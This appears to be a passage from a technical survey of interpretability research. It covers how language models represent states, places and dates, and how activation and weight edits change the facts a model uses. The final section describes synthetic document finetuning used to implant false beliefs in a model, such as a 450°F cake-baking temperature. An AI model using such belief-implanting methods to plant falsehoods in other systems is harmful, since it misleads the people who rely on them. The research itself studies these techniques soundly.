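Work from 2026 suggests two ways to edit a belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) distinguishes the slot that holds a value, such as "coffee", from a router that selects between a character's belief and reality. Changing the value is a state edit, while changing the router makes the model answer from a different perspective, much as steering an Othello model changes which game's rules it follows. *Mechanist* (2026) reports steering of the second kind. It identifies two groups of attention heads, one that keeps other people's beliefs from distorting factual answers and one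 that keeps the model's own knowledge from overriding what another person believes. Adjusting these heads moved the answers towards the perspective the question required.

Such a router need not be specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found attention heads in Qwen2.5 14B that track any mismatch between a representation, such as a belief or a photograph, and the current state of the world. Their comparison tasks included stories about photographs that no longer match the scene and tasks without natural language. The study leaves open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs.

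### Following a series of rearrangements

The stories about drinks contain only one action per object. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied long series of changes by training GPT-2 and Pythia models to follow up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the order after each one. Many other tracking problems, including finite automata such as the cart on its strip, can be rewritten as rearrangements of five objects.

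They considered four algorithms that a transformer might use:

| Algorithm | Method | Earlier positions that stop mattering in deeper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one rearrangement per layer | One more per layer |
| Parallel | Combines everything within a fixed number of layers | All of them at once |
| Associative | Combines neighbouring stretches, which double in length at each layer | About twice as many per layer |
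| Parity-associative | First finds whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then combines stretches | A mixture of the previous two patterns |

To tell them apart, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a series and then restored the original activations at all positions up to a chosen point, one layer at a time. If this brought back the original answer, the restored positions still mattered at that layer. They also trained probes to find when the final order and the parity of the number of swaps (odd or even) became readable.

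Some models matched the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one, even when the models differed only in the order of their training data. None showed signs of working step by step. Models that matched the associative pattern generally did better on longer series. Li, Guo and Andreas note that matching an algorithm's pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses exactly that algorithm.

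The associative algorithm explains why an edit at one token may not reach later ones. Suppose there are eight rearrangements, a₁ to a₈. The table shows what the eighth position contains after each layer:

| After layer | Contents of position 8 | Position it has just read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₇ and a₈ combined | 7 |
| 2 | a₅ to a₈ combined | 6 |
| 3 | a₁ to a₈ combined | 4 |

The complete order after six rearrangements first appears at position 6 in the third layer. By then, position 8 has already received the only information it uses from position 6, which is the combination of a₅ and a₆. Changing the complete order at position 6 would therefore change the model's answer there but not its answer at position 8.

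### Objects in boxes

Li, Guo and Andreas left open whether models use the same algorithms for ordinary language. Tang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), using texts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a question about one box. A model that kept a running record would update its representation after every change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) calls this hypothesis a "Global State Update".

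Tang and colleagues found no record of every box's contents in CodeLlama 13B. At the last token, linear probes could tell whether a mentioned object was in the box in question nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%), but they could name the box that held a given object less than 30% of the time (chance was 12%). The box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers either, and the model's representations of the sentences describing changes contained no running record of the affected boxes. The model seems to gather the relevant facts in parallel once it reaches the question. Tests on Llama 3.1 70B supported this conclusion.

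Tang and colleagues suspect that these models can avoid step-by-step tracking because the text names every object that moves. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its easier classes cover facts that never change and updates that state the new value directly. Its hardest class covers unrestricted tracking, such as tracking rearrangements of five objects.

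Gathering facts this way leads to mistakes when the text removes an object. CodeLlama attaches a "remove" tag to the object's name, which makes the model less likely to mention that object, whichever box the question is about. Erasing the tag at the name brought the object back into the answer, but erasing the corresponding signal at the box number did not, even though a probe could read the removal more accurately there. Because the tag's effect doesn't depend on the box, Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of error, then tried to correct them by erasing the tag.

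| Text | Errors, 13B (%) | Errors, 70B (%) | Corrected, 13B (%) | Corrected, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a hat from the wrong box | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| Removes one of two pills in different boxes | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| Removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

The first case is somewhat unclear, because a reader might assume that the text named the wrong box by mistake. The other two are genuine failures. The larger model made far fewer errors, and its 50% in the last row is based on only about three texts. The edit helped least with the peach, as expected, because the model must also work out which action came last.

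Longer texts make the problem worse. The signal at the box number, which would support a correct removal, weakens as the number of changes grows. The tag on the object's name is less precise but stays fairly stable. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps models because it breaks the text into shorter stretches.

### Where to edit a story

In a model trained on Othello, researchers can flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by editing it at the latest move, because the model computes the whole board there. When a model answers a question about a story, its representation at the question's last token contains little beyond what that question needs, so an edit there changes only that answer. To change the model's representation of the situation, researchers have to edit the representations at the tokens that describe it.

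Such an edit can be more practical than an Othello edit, which probably has to be repeated at every new move. All later questions about a story draw on the same tokens, so after a single change to the text's activations, Feng and Steinhardt could ask about either Alice or Bob and get the swapped answer. But they held the rest of the text's activations fixed. In ordinary use, later sentences would have their own copies of the information, and a long text may mention the same fact several times. Later layers can also still read the original words, which may be why removing a passage from a maze often failed. The beaker edit largely avoided this problem because the decoder could read only the encoder's output, where the researchers had replaced the whole description of the beaker.

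Edits to a model's representation of a story have also been tested less strictly than edits to its representation of a board. An edit that flips a disc has to change a list of legal moves, while most of the story experiments check a single answer with only two or three plausible options. They establish that the model uses the edited information for that answer, but not whether it would go on to write about Alice as someone who lives in Bangkok, with Thai neighbours and a different climate. Only the beaker experiment scored what the model wrote next.

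## Geography and the calendar in models trained on ordinary text

The stories in the previous section stated where each person lived and what each cup contained, but a prompt that only mentions Cairo doesn't give the city's latitude. A model that represents the latitude must draw on what it learned in training. Researchers can read places, dates, weekdays and months from the activations of ordinary language models, but they disagree about how much of this the models compute and how much follows directly from which words occur together.

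### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of places, people and works, and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. The probes predicted latitude and longitude for places, year of death for historical figures, and date of release or publication for works. The table gives R² on names held out from the probes' training.

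| Names | Number | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

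Nonlinear probes did little better. The New York results are poor probably because most of the names are obscure.

A high probe score need not mean that the model has a map. If the model represents only which country each place is in, a linear probe could still score well by weighting each country's direction by that country's latitude. The probe would put every French town in the middle of France, and the geographic information would come from its training labels rather than from the model.

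Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time when they trained the probes. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would score 0.5. Leaving out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164 for the largest model. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence for a map, since the model might also have separate features for regions that cross borders.

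Llama 2 is now several generations old. More recent experiments have used the Llama 3 family, mostly to study calendars and small scenes, but the closest re-examination of the maps used Llama 2 again.

### What word associations already contain

Places in the same region tend to appear in text alongside the same languages, institutions and neighbouring towns, so counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map. For this reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who require that a world model be learned and not already present in the input, say that the Llama 2 maps need more work. Earlier studies had recovered the positions of cities from word statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not test word vectors on their own data.

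Barenholtz (2026) made that comparison in *World Properties without World Models*. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that an algorithm learns for each word from the words that occur near it. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. He also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. The table covers the places and people that have an article vector.

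| Representation | Latitude (R²) | Median error in place (km) | Year of death (R²) | Median error in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Article vectors | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Individual words show where some of the information comes from. The vectors for eastern places are more similar to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western places are more similar to those for American universities.

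Most of Llama 2's advantage comes from picking the right country or century. Placing every town at the average position of its true country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude, better than any row in the table. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's predictions and the true latitudes was only 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the article vectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average position every time.

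Averaging the word vectors in a name is a fair test of whether the map was already in the input, because the average is a simple function of the words. It explains only about half the variation. The R² for latitude rises from 0.53 with the average of Llama 2's own input vectors to 0.88 by layer 24, so the network computes a good deal of the map. The article vectors come with the right place already identified, so their success suggests that the network may mainly be working out which place a name refers to and collecting that place's associations. However, the article vectors match Pythia only in R², and their median error is twice as large. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack maps, and he notes that models larger than Llama 2 7B may contain more than this coarse sorting.

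### How language statistics produce circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived these shapes mathematically. They start from a score for each pair of words,

M(i, j) = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be by chance. Standard algorithms learn word vectors whose inner products approximate these scores. The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the score depends only on the distance between two words in time or space. March and May, for instance, should have the same score as August and October.

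As an example, suppose the name of a season occurs near itself three times as often as chance, near the neighbouring seasons exactly as often as chance, and near the opposite season a third as often. The scores are 1, 0 and −1, and these vectors reproduce all of them:

| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the algorithm had only the counts.

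When there are more words, the same symmetry produces vectors made up of waves, and the longest waves are the strongest. The two strongest waves for the months form a circle. Years do not repeat, so they form an open curve with ripples. For places, the waves run across the map, and a weighted sum of enough of them approximates latitude or longitude, which is why a linear probe can read the coordinates. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted patterns in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in a language model's activations, including the patterns for the 48 contiguous US states.

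When Karkada and colleagues removed all the counts of months appearing together, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are associated with a season, and their counts were enough to restore the circle.

The proofs apply to word vectors, and the match with language models is empirical. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, point out that training statistics cannot explain shapes that form within a single prompt, such as Park and colleagues' grids of unrelated words. But the prompt has its own statistics, since words that are neighbours on the grid appear next to each other in the walk.

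### Editing dates and positions

A model could use its map even if the map came from word statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of such use by searching for single neurons that track time or place. The activation of one neuron in Llama 2 7B correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed this activation at different values in prompts that named a famous work and ended with "was written in 19", which changed the predicted decade for all three works tested. Setting one "space neuron" to zero most harmed the model's predictions of the code for a town's type of climate. When they set another to zero, the most harmed predictions were often of the word "Europe", as after "the highest mountain in".

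The model evidently uses some information about time and place, but these tests do not show that it uses a map. Gurnee and Tegmark did not shift the model's representation of a city along the probe's latitude direction and check whether the model then described a different climate or different neighbours.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) edited positions in small scenes described in a sentence or two, such as a cup above a table with a book to the left of the cup. Linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B could identify the spatial relations almost perfectly. If the model represents space with three axes, the directions for "above" and "below" should be opposite, and the direction for "above and right" should be the sum of those for "above" and "right".

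The directions for opposite spatial relations were nearly opposite after the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, but much less so in the full activation space. At layer 24, "in front" and "behind" were within 6 degrees of being opposite in the reduced space but 84 degrees off in the full space, which made them nearly perpendicular. "Left" and "right" were closer to opposite, at 15 degrees off in the full space.

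Tehenan and colleagues then added a direction at the last token, just before the model answered, and asked it where the object was.

| Direction added | Answers that named it (%) |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that does not explain the result for "behind", which is one word. They also conclude that the model uses the spatial representation when it generates text, but an edit this close to the answer may only make the word "above" more likely, without changing where the model represents the cup. A stronger test would edit the description and ask a question whose answer is not a direction, such as which object is lowest.

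### Adding days and months

Date arithmetic lets researchers ask a question whose answer differs from the day or month they edit. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations of weekdays and months by grouping similar sparse autoencoder features. They then tested whether models use these circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

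| Model | Weekdays, correct of 49 | Months, correct of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 also has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a model can have a readable circle without being able to calculate with it.

If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, two days from Saturday is 5 + 2 = 7, which wraps round to 0, or Monday. On a circle, day a has the position

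c(a) = (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)),

and adding two days means turning by two-sevenths of a full circle.

Engels and colleagues trained a probe to read this position at the word for the day, then replaced the activation with

x′ = x̄ + V(c(a′) − c̄).

x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, c̄ is the probe's reading of that average, a′ is the new day, and V converts positions on the circle back into activations. The edit discards the original activation, so information about the day can come only from the circle. Moving Monday to Saturday in "Two days from Monday is" should change the answer from Wednesday to Monday. In the early layers, such edits shifted the scores almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the new day. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle, as it does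 in the taxi model's goal compass.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by moving around a circle of days or months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. The sum appears at the last token in layer 18, where numbers have positions on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 10 places 2 and 14 two steps apart, whereas they would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

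The evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. When the researchers copied the part of the activations that encodes the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Conversely, copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14 or 114. Over 60% of such transfers gave the expected number or that number plus 100. The model often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month, so many of its errors arise when it converts the sum back to a month.

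Feucht and colleagues found the part to copy by searching for whatever changed the output, a method that can pick out misleading directions. A second experiment reduces this concern, because probes trained only on ordinary addition could also steer the answers about weekdays, months and hours. For this to work, the researchers had to scale the edited features to ten times their normal size.

These results are compatible with the earlier edits, which changed the model's starting day or month, but they show that such edits have limits. Early in the network, moving a point on the circle changes the starting month, but at layer 18 a researcher has to change a number instead. The answer forms a clear circle only from about layer 22.

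### Steering along a curve

When activations lie on a circle, editing them along a straight line can produce a state outside the normal range. For example, if winter is at (1, 0) and summer is at (−1, 0), the point halfway between them is (0, 0), which is equally far from all four seasons. An edit that followed the circle could instead pass through spring at (0, 1).

Wurgaft and colleagues therefore edit along the curve, a method they call manifold steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and fitted a smooth curve s through the averages. If u₀ and u₁ are the positions of two answers along the curve, and x₀ and x₁ are their activations, the two kinds of path are

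straight: x(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

curved: x(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁),

with t running from 0 to 1. At each step, x(t) replaces the model's activation. On the curved path from one weekday to another, probability moved through the days in between. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day near the midpoint. The table shows how far the outputs along each path were from those the model produces without edits.

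| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Part of this improvement is expected, since a path through averages of normal activations should give fairly normal outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the more informative reverse experiment, in which they chose a smooth series of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the curve more closely than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays.

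The method also worked on a two-dimensional surface. With a prompt that arranged words on a 5×5 grid, the researchers could move the represented position along a single row or column. In a video model of a car in a valley, straight edits produced frames with a blurred car, while curved edits moved the car smoothly up the hill.

The straight and curved paths end at the same point, so the curve offers no advantage for simply replacing Tuesday with Friday. It helps with intermediate values, and with edits whose strength the researcher cannot set exactly. In tests on artificial data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that curved edits did better than straight ones when the curvature was high. Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the order of the days or ages to fit their curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to avoid this by recovering the curve from unlabelled data.

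All the language experiments in manifold steering changed the answer itself, late in the network. Wurgaft and colleagues leave for future work the harder case of changing a quantity that the model uses to work out a different answer. For example, a model might use a city's latitude to predict its climate.

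## Changing what a large model takes to be true

A language model can state that the Space Needle is in Seattle and use that fact to answer other questions, such as which state the tower is in. Researchers can change such a fact for one run by editing activations, or permanently by editing weights. Both methods can change a single answer fairly easily, but also changing the answers that depend on the fact is harder.

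### Swapping a concept during one run

The prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" never mentions Texas. A model that completes it in two steps has to represent Texas before answering "Austin", so replacing that representation with one of another state should change the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

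The researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers that used 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, instead of neurons. They then traced how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut that bypassed the Texas features.

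To test this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt, about Oakland, and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps needed a stronger edit, all of them to places that were not US states. These examples are selected successes, since the tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

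Anthropic published a larger test in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses a different way of finding directions, called the Jacobian lens. At each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation h at one position would change the final activations at that position and later ones. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

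J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token. An activation that extends along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to output "spider" now or later. The direction can be active even if the model never outputs the word.

To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers measured how far the activation extends along each of the two directions and exchanged the amounts:

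c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

The columns of V are the two directions, V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V, and σ swaps the two numbers in c. For example, if the directions are the first two axes, the edit changes the activation (5, 1, 7) to (1, 5, 7).

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. After the swap, it answered 6, the number of legs on an ant. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the expected new answer ranked first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

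The "ant" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "6". To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers themselves at different depths. The concept swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests the model still had to work out the answer from the new concept.

The researchers also tested whether one edit could change the answers to several questions. In prompts about France's capital, language and continent, they replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China", and each answer changed to the one for China. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was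 only weakly active along its lens direction, so the model may have represented the concept in some other form in those cases.

### What a swap leaves unchanged

The lens directions account for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations. To measure how much they matter, the researchers built another direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split each of these directions into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a much larger remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the smaller part produced the expected answer 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens directions at their original values, so most of its effect also passed through them.

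Other tasks do not depend on these directions. In one experiment, a model read a Spanish passage, and researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while it read the question. When the model was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

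That swap covered only the question, so the model could still have read the language from the words of the passage, which kept their original activations. A second experiment avoids this problem by editing every position. While the model worked with text broken into lines of about equal length, the researchers edited its activations to change any number from 40 to 49 into the corresponding number from 60 to 69. The model then reported a line length of 65 characters instead of 46, but it still broke new lines in the right place. The lens showed no number while the model was only breaking lines, so the model must have tracked the length in a form that the swap could not change.

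A swap therefore changes the version of a fact that the model uses for reports and for many multi-step answers, but it leaves other versions unchanged. As a result, some of what the model computes from the fact stays the same.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Lasting edits require a choice of which weights to change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, chose them with a method called causal tracing, which compares three runs of the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

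1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation.

If restoring an activation makes the model answer "Seattle" again, that activation carried information the answer depends on. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject's name in the 15th layer, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the output of MLP layers at that token recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

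Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. Attention heads in later layers then move this information to the end of the prompt. To test this, they tried to write a new fact into one of those MLP layers.

### Writing a fact into the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. A key k represents a subject, and multiplying it by W retrieves a value v, which represents what the model has stored about that subject.

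To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds its key k*, by averaging the activations at the end of the name over a number of short texts. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. An added penalty keeps the model's description of what the Space Needle is from changing. The last step changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

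Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The matrix C records which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the updates that make k* retrieve v*, this one changes the values for the sampled keys the least.

A small example shows what C does. Suppose values have two numbers, the first for Seattle and the second for Paris. The key for Pike Place Market is (1, 0), the key for the Space Needle is (1, 1), and both retrieve (1, 0), meaning Seattle. In the sample, the key (1, 0) occurs four times and (0, 1) once, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

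C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and Λ = (−1, 1) / 1.25 = (−0.8, 0.8).

| Key | Before | After ROME | After the same edit without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pike Place Market (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Both edits change the Space Needle's location to Paris. The edit that uses C leaves the market mostly in Seattle, because the formula puts more of the change in the direction that common keys rarely use.

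Meng and colleagues tested the editor on false facts that the model had initially given a low probability. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer after an edit, how often it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and how often it kept the right answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| Method | New fact (%) | Reworded (%) | Similar subjects unchanged (%) |
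|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training on the fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Training with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

All three methods taught the model the new answer, but only ROME did well on both of the other measures. When ROME changed the field of the physicist Pierre Curie to medicine, the model described him as collaborating with the physician Joseph Lister and inventing the first vaccine. It placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

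The text about Curie shows some consequences of the new profession, but the model made up the details. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. An edit to the Space Needle's location doesn't carry over to prompts that begin with the city and ask for its landmark, which require a separate edit.

The edits are also easy to recognise because every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer.

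### Why the location does not predict the best edit

If causal tracing finds where a model recalls a fact, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. ROME normally edits GPT-J's sixth layer, but for many facts, tracing pointed to the first three layers or to layers 16 to 20.

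They measured the success of an edit by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, gives 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At the sixth layer, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing placed there.

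One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME almost always worked. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this cannot be the whole reason, because they found much the same with other measures of success, with three other editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is close to what tracing does.

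Both sets of findings can hold because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Suppose several layers together contribute 3 points in favour of Seattle. If an edit at a different layer contributes 10 points in favour of Paris, the model will answer Paris. ROME searches for a value that changes the answer, so it can find one strong enough to override the original fact without removing it. Hase and colleagues suggest this kind of override, though they find it puzzling that the choice of layer matters so little when later layers depend on the output of earlier ones.

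Tracing was still useful for finding which token and which kind of component to edit. On average, ROME's edits also generalised best in the middle layers, as Meng and colleagues had expected. But tracing an individual fact did not show which layer was best to edit for that fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. Similarly, an activation edit can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use.

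### Testing the consequences of an edited fact

Rewording a prompt does not test whether an edit has changed other facts in the model. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) assembled 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences, limited to facts within two steps of the edited one. In their example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

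| Test | Question | Correct result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Now includes Prince |
| Step after the edit | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's |
| Step before the edit | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Other name | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
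| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson Prince's sibling? | Still yes |
| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the target fact but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Later papers disagree about which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) identifies questions that take two steps as the hardest, with results getting worse as the number of steps grows, while *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical consequences as the hardest.

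ROME's design may explain why such questions are difficult. It attaches the new value to the key for "Prince". A question about Carminowe starts from a different key, and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't name Prince. The model may identify the founder as Prince only after the edited layer, too late to retrieve the new sibling.

The best scores came from stating the new fact in the prompt, which changes no weights. Attention can then bring the fact to wherever it is relevant, as it does with the facts in a story. But the change lasts only while the fact is in the prompt, and the model still made many errors.

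### Protecting what the edit should not change

Weight edits can also damage a model's general abilities, as Jia-Chen Gu and colleagues found in 2024. Akshat Gupta and colleagues found the same year that large numbers of edits lead to gradual and then catastrophic forgetting. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) cites both studies.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced an editor meant to prevent this. It restricts each change Δ to the null space of a set of protected keys K₀, so that

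ΔK₀ = 0 and therefore (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀.

In the example with the two landmarks, ROME moved Pike Place Market slightly towards Paris. If the edit protects the market's key, (1, 0), it can use only the second number of each key. A change with the rows (0, −1) and (0, 1) still moves the Space Needle to Paris and leaves the market where it was. In a real model, this protects only the keys in the sample and linear combinations of them.

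The constraint does not help with ripple effects and may even prevent them. If Carminowe's key is among the protected ones, the edit to Prince cannot change what the model retrieves for Carminowe, although his list of siblings ought to change. The null space does not contain information about which facts are unrelated to the edit and should therefore be protected.

### Training on documents about a false fact

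Another approach, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on many documents that treat the new fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and prompting. The paper built on an earlier pipeline by Rowan Wang and colleagues.

One false fact the researchers used is that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which this is true, with background, reasons and likely consequences. A language model then generated types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a tag before each synthetic document. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to mention the fact in answers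 to unrelated questions.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. For the comparison with AlphaEdit, they split the description of each fact into single-sentence claims and edited these into the model. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive instructions and used the most effective one.

They measured belief depth, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. To test generality, the first part of belief depth, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The temperature affects all three, but none of the requests states it. Prompted models and those trained on documents usually answered in line with the false fact, unless it was very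 implausible. Models edited with AlphaEdit often reproduced one aspect of the false fact but did not apply it consistently.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because its designers did not intend it for narratives with many connected claims. Still, the comparison does show that making many separate edits did not produce a coherent account. The prompting results fit those of Cohen and colleagues, who also found that a fact carried over to other questions better when it was stated in the prompt than when it was edited into the weights.

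### Challenging an implanted fact

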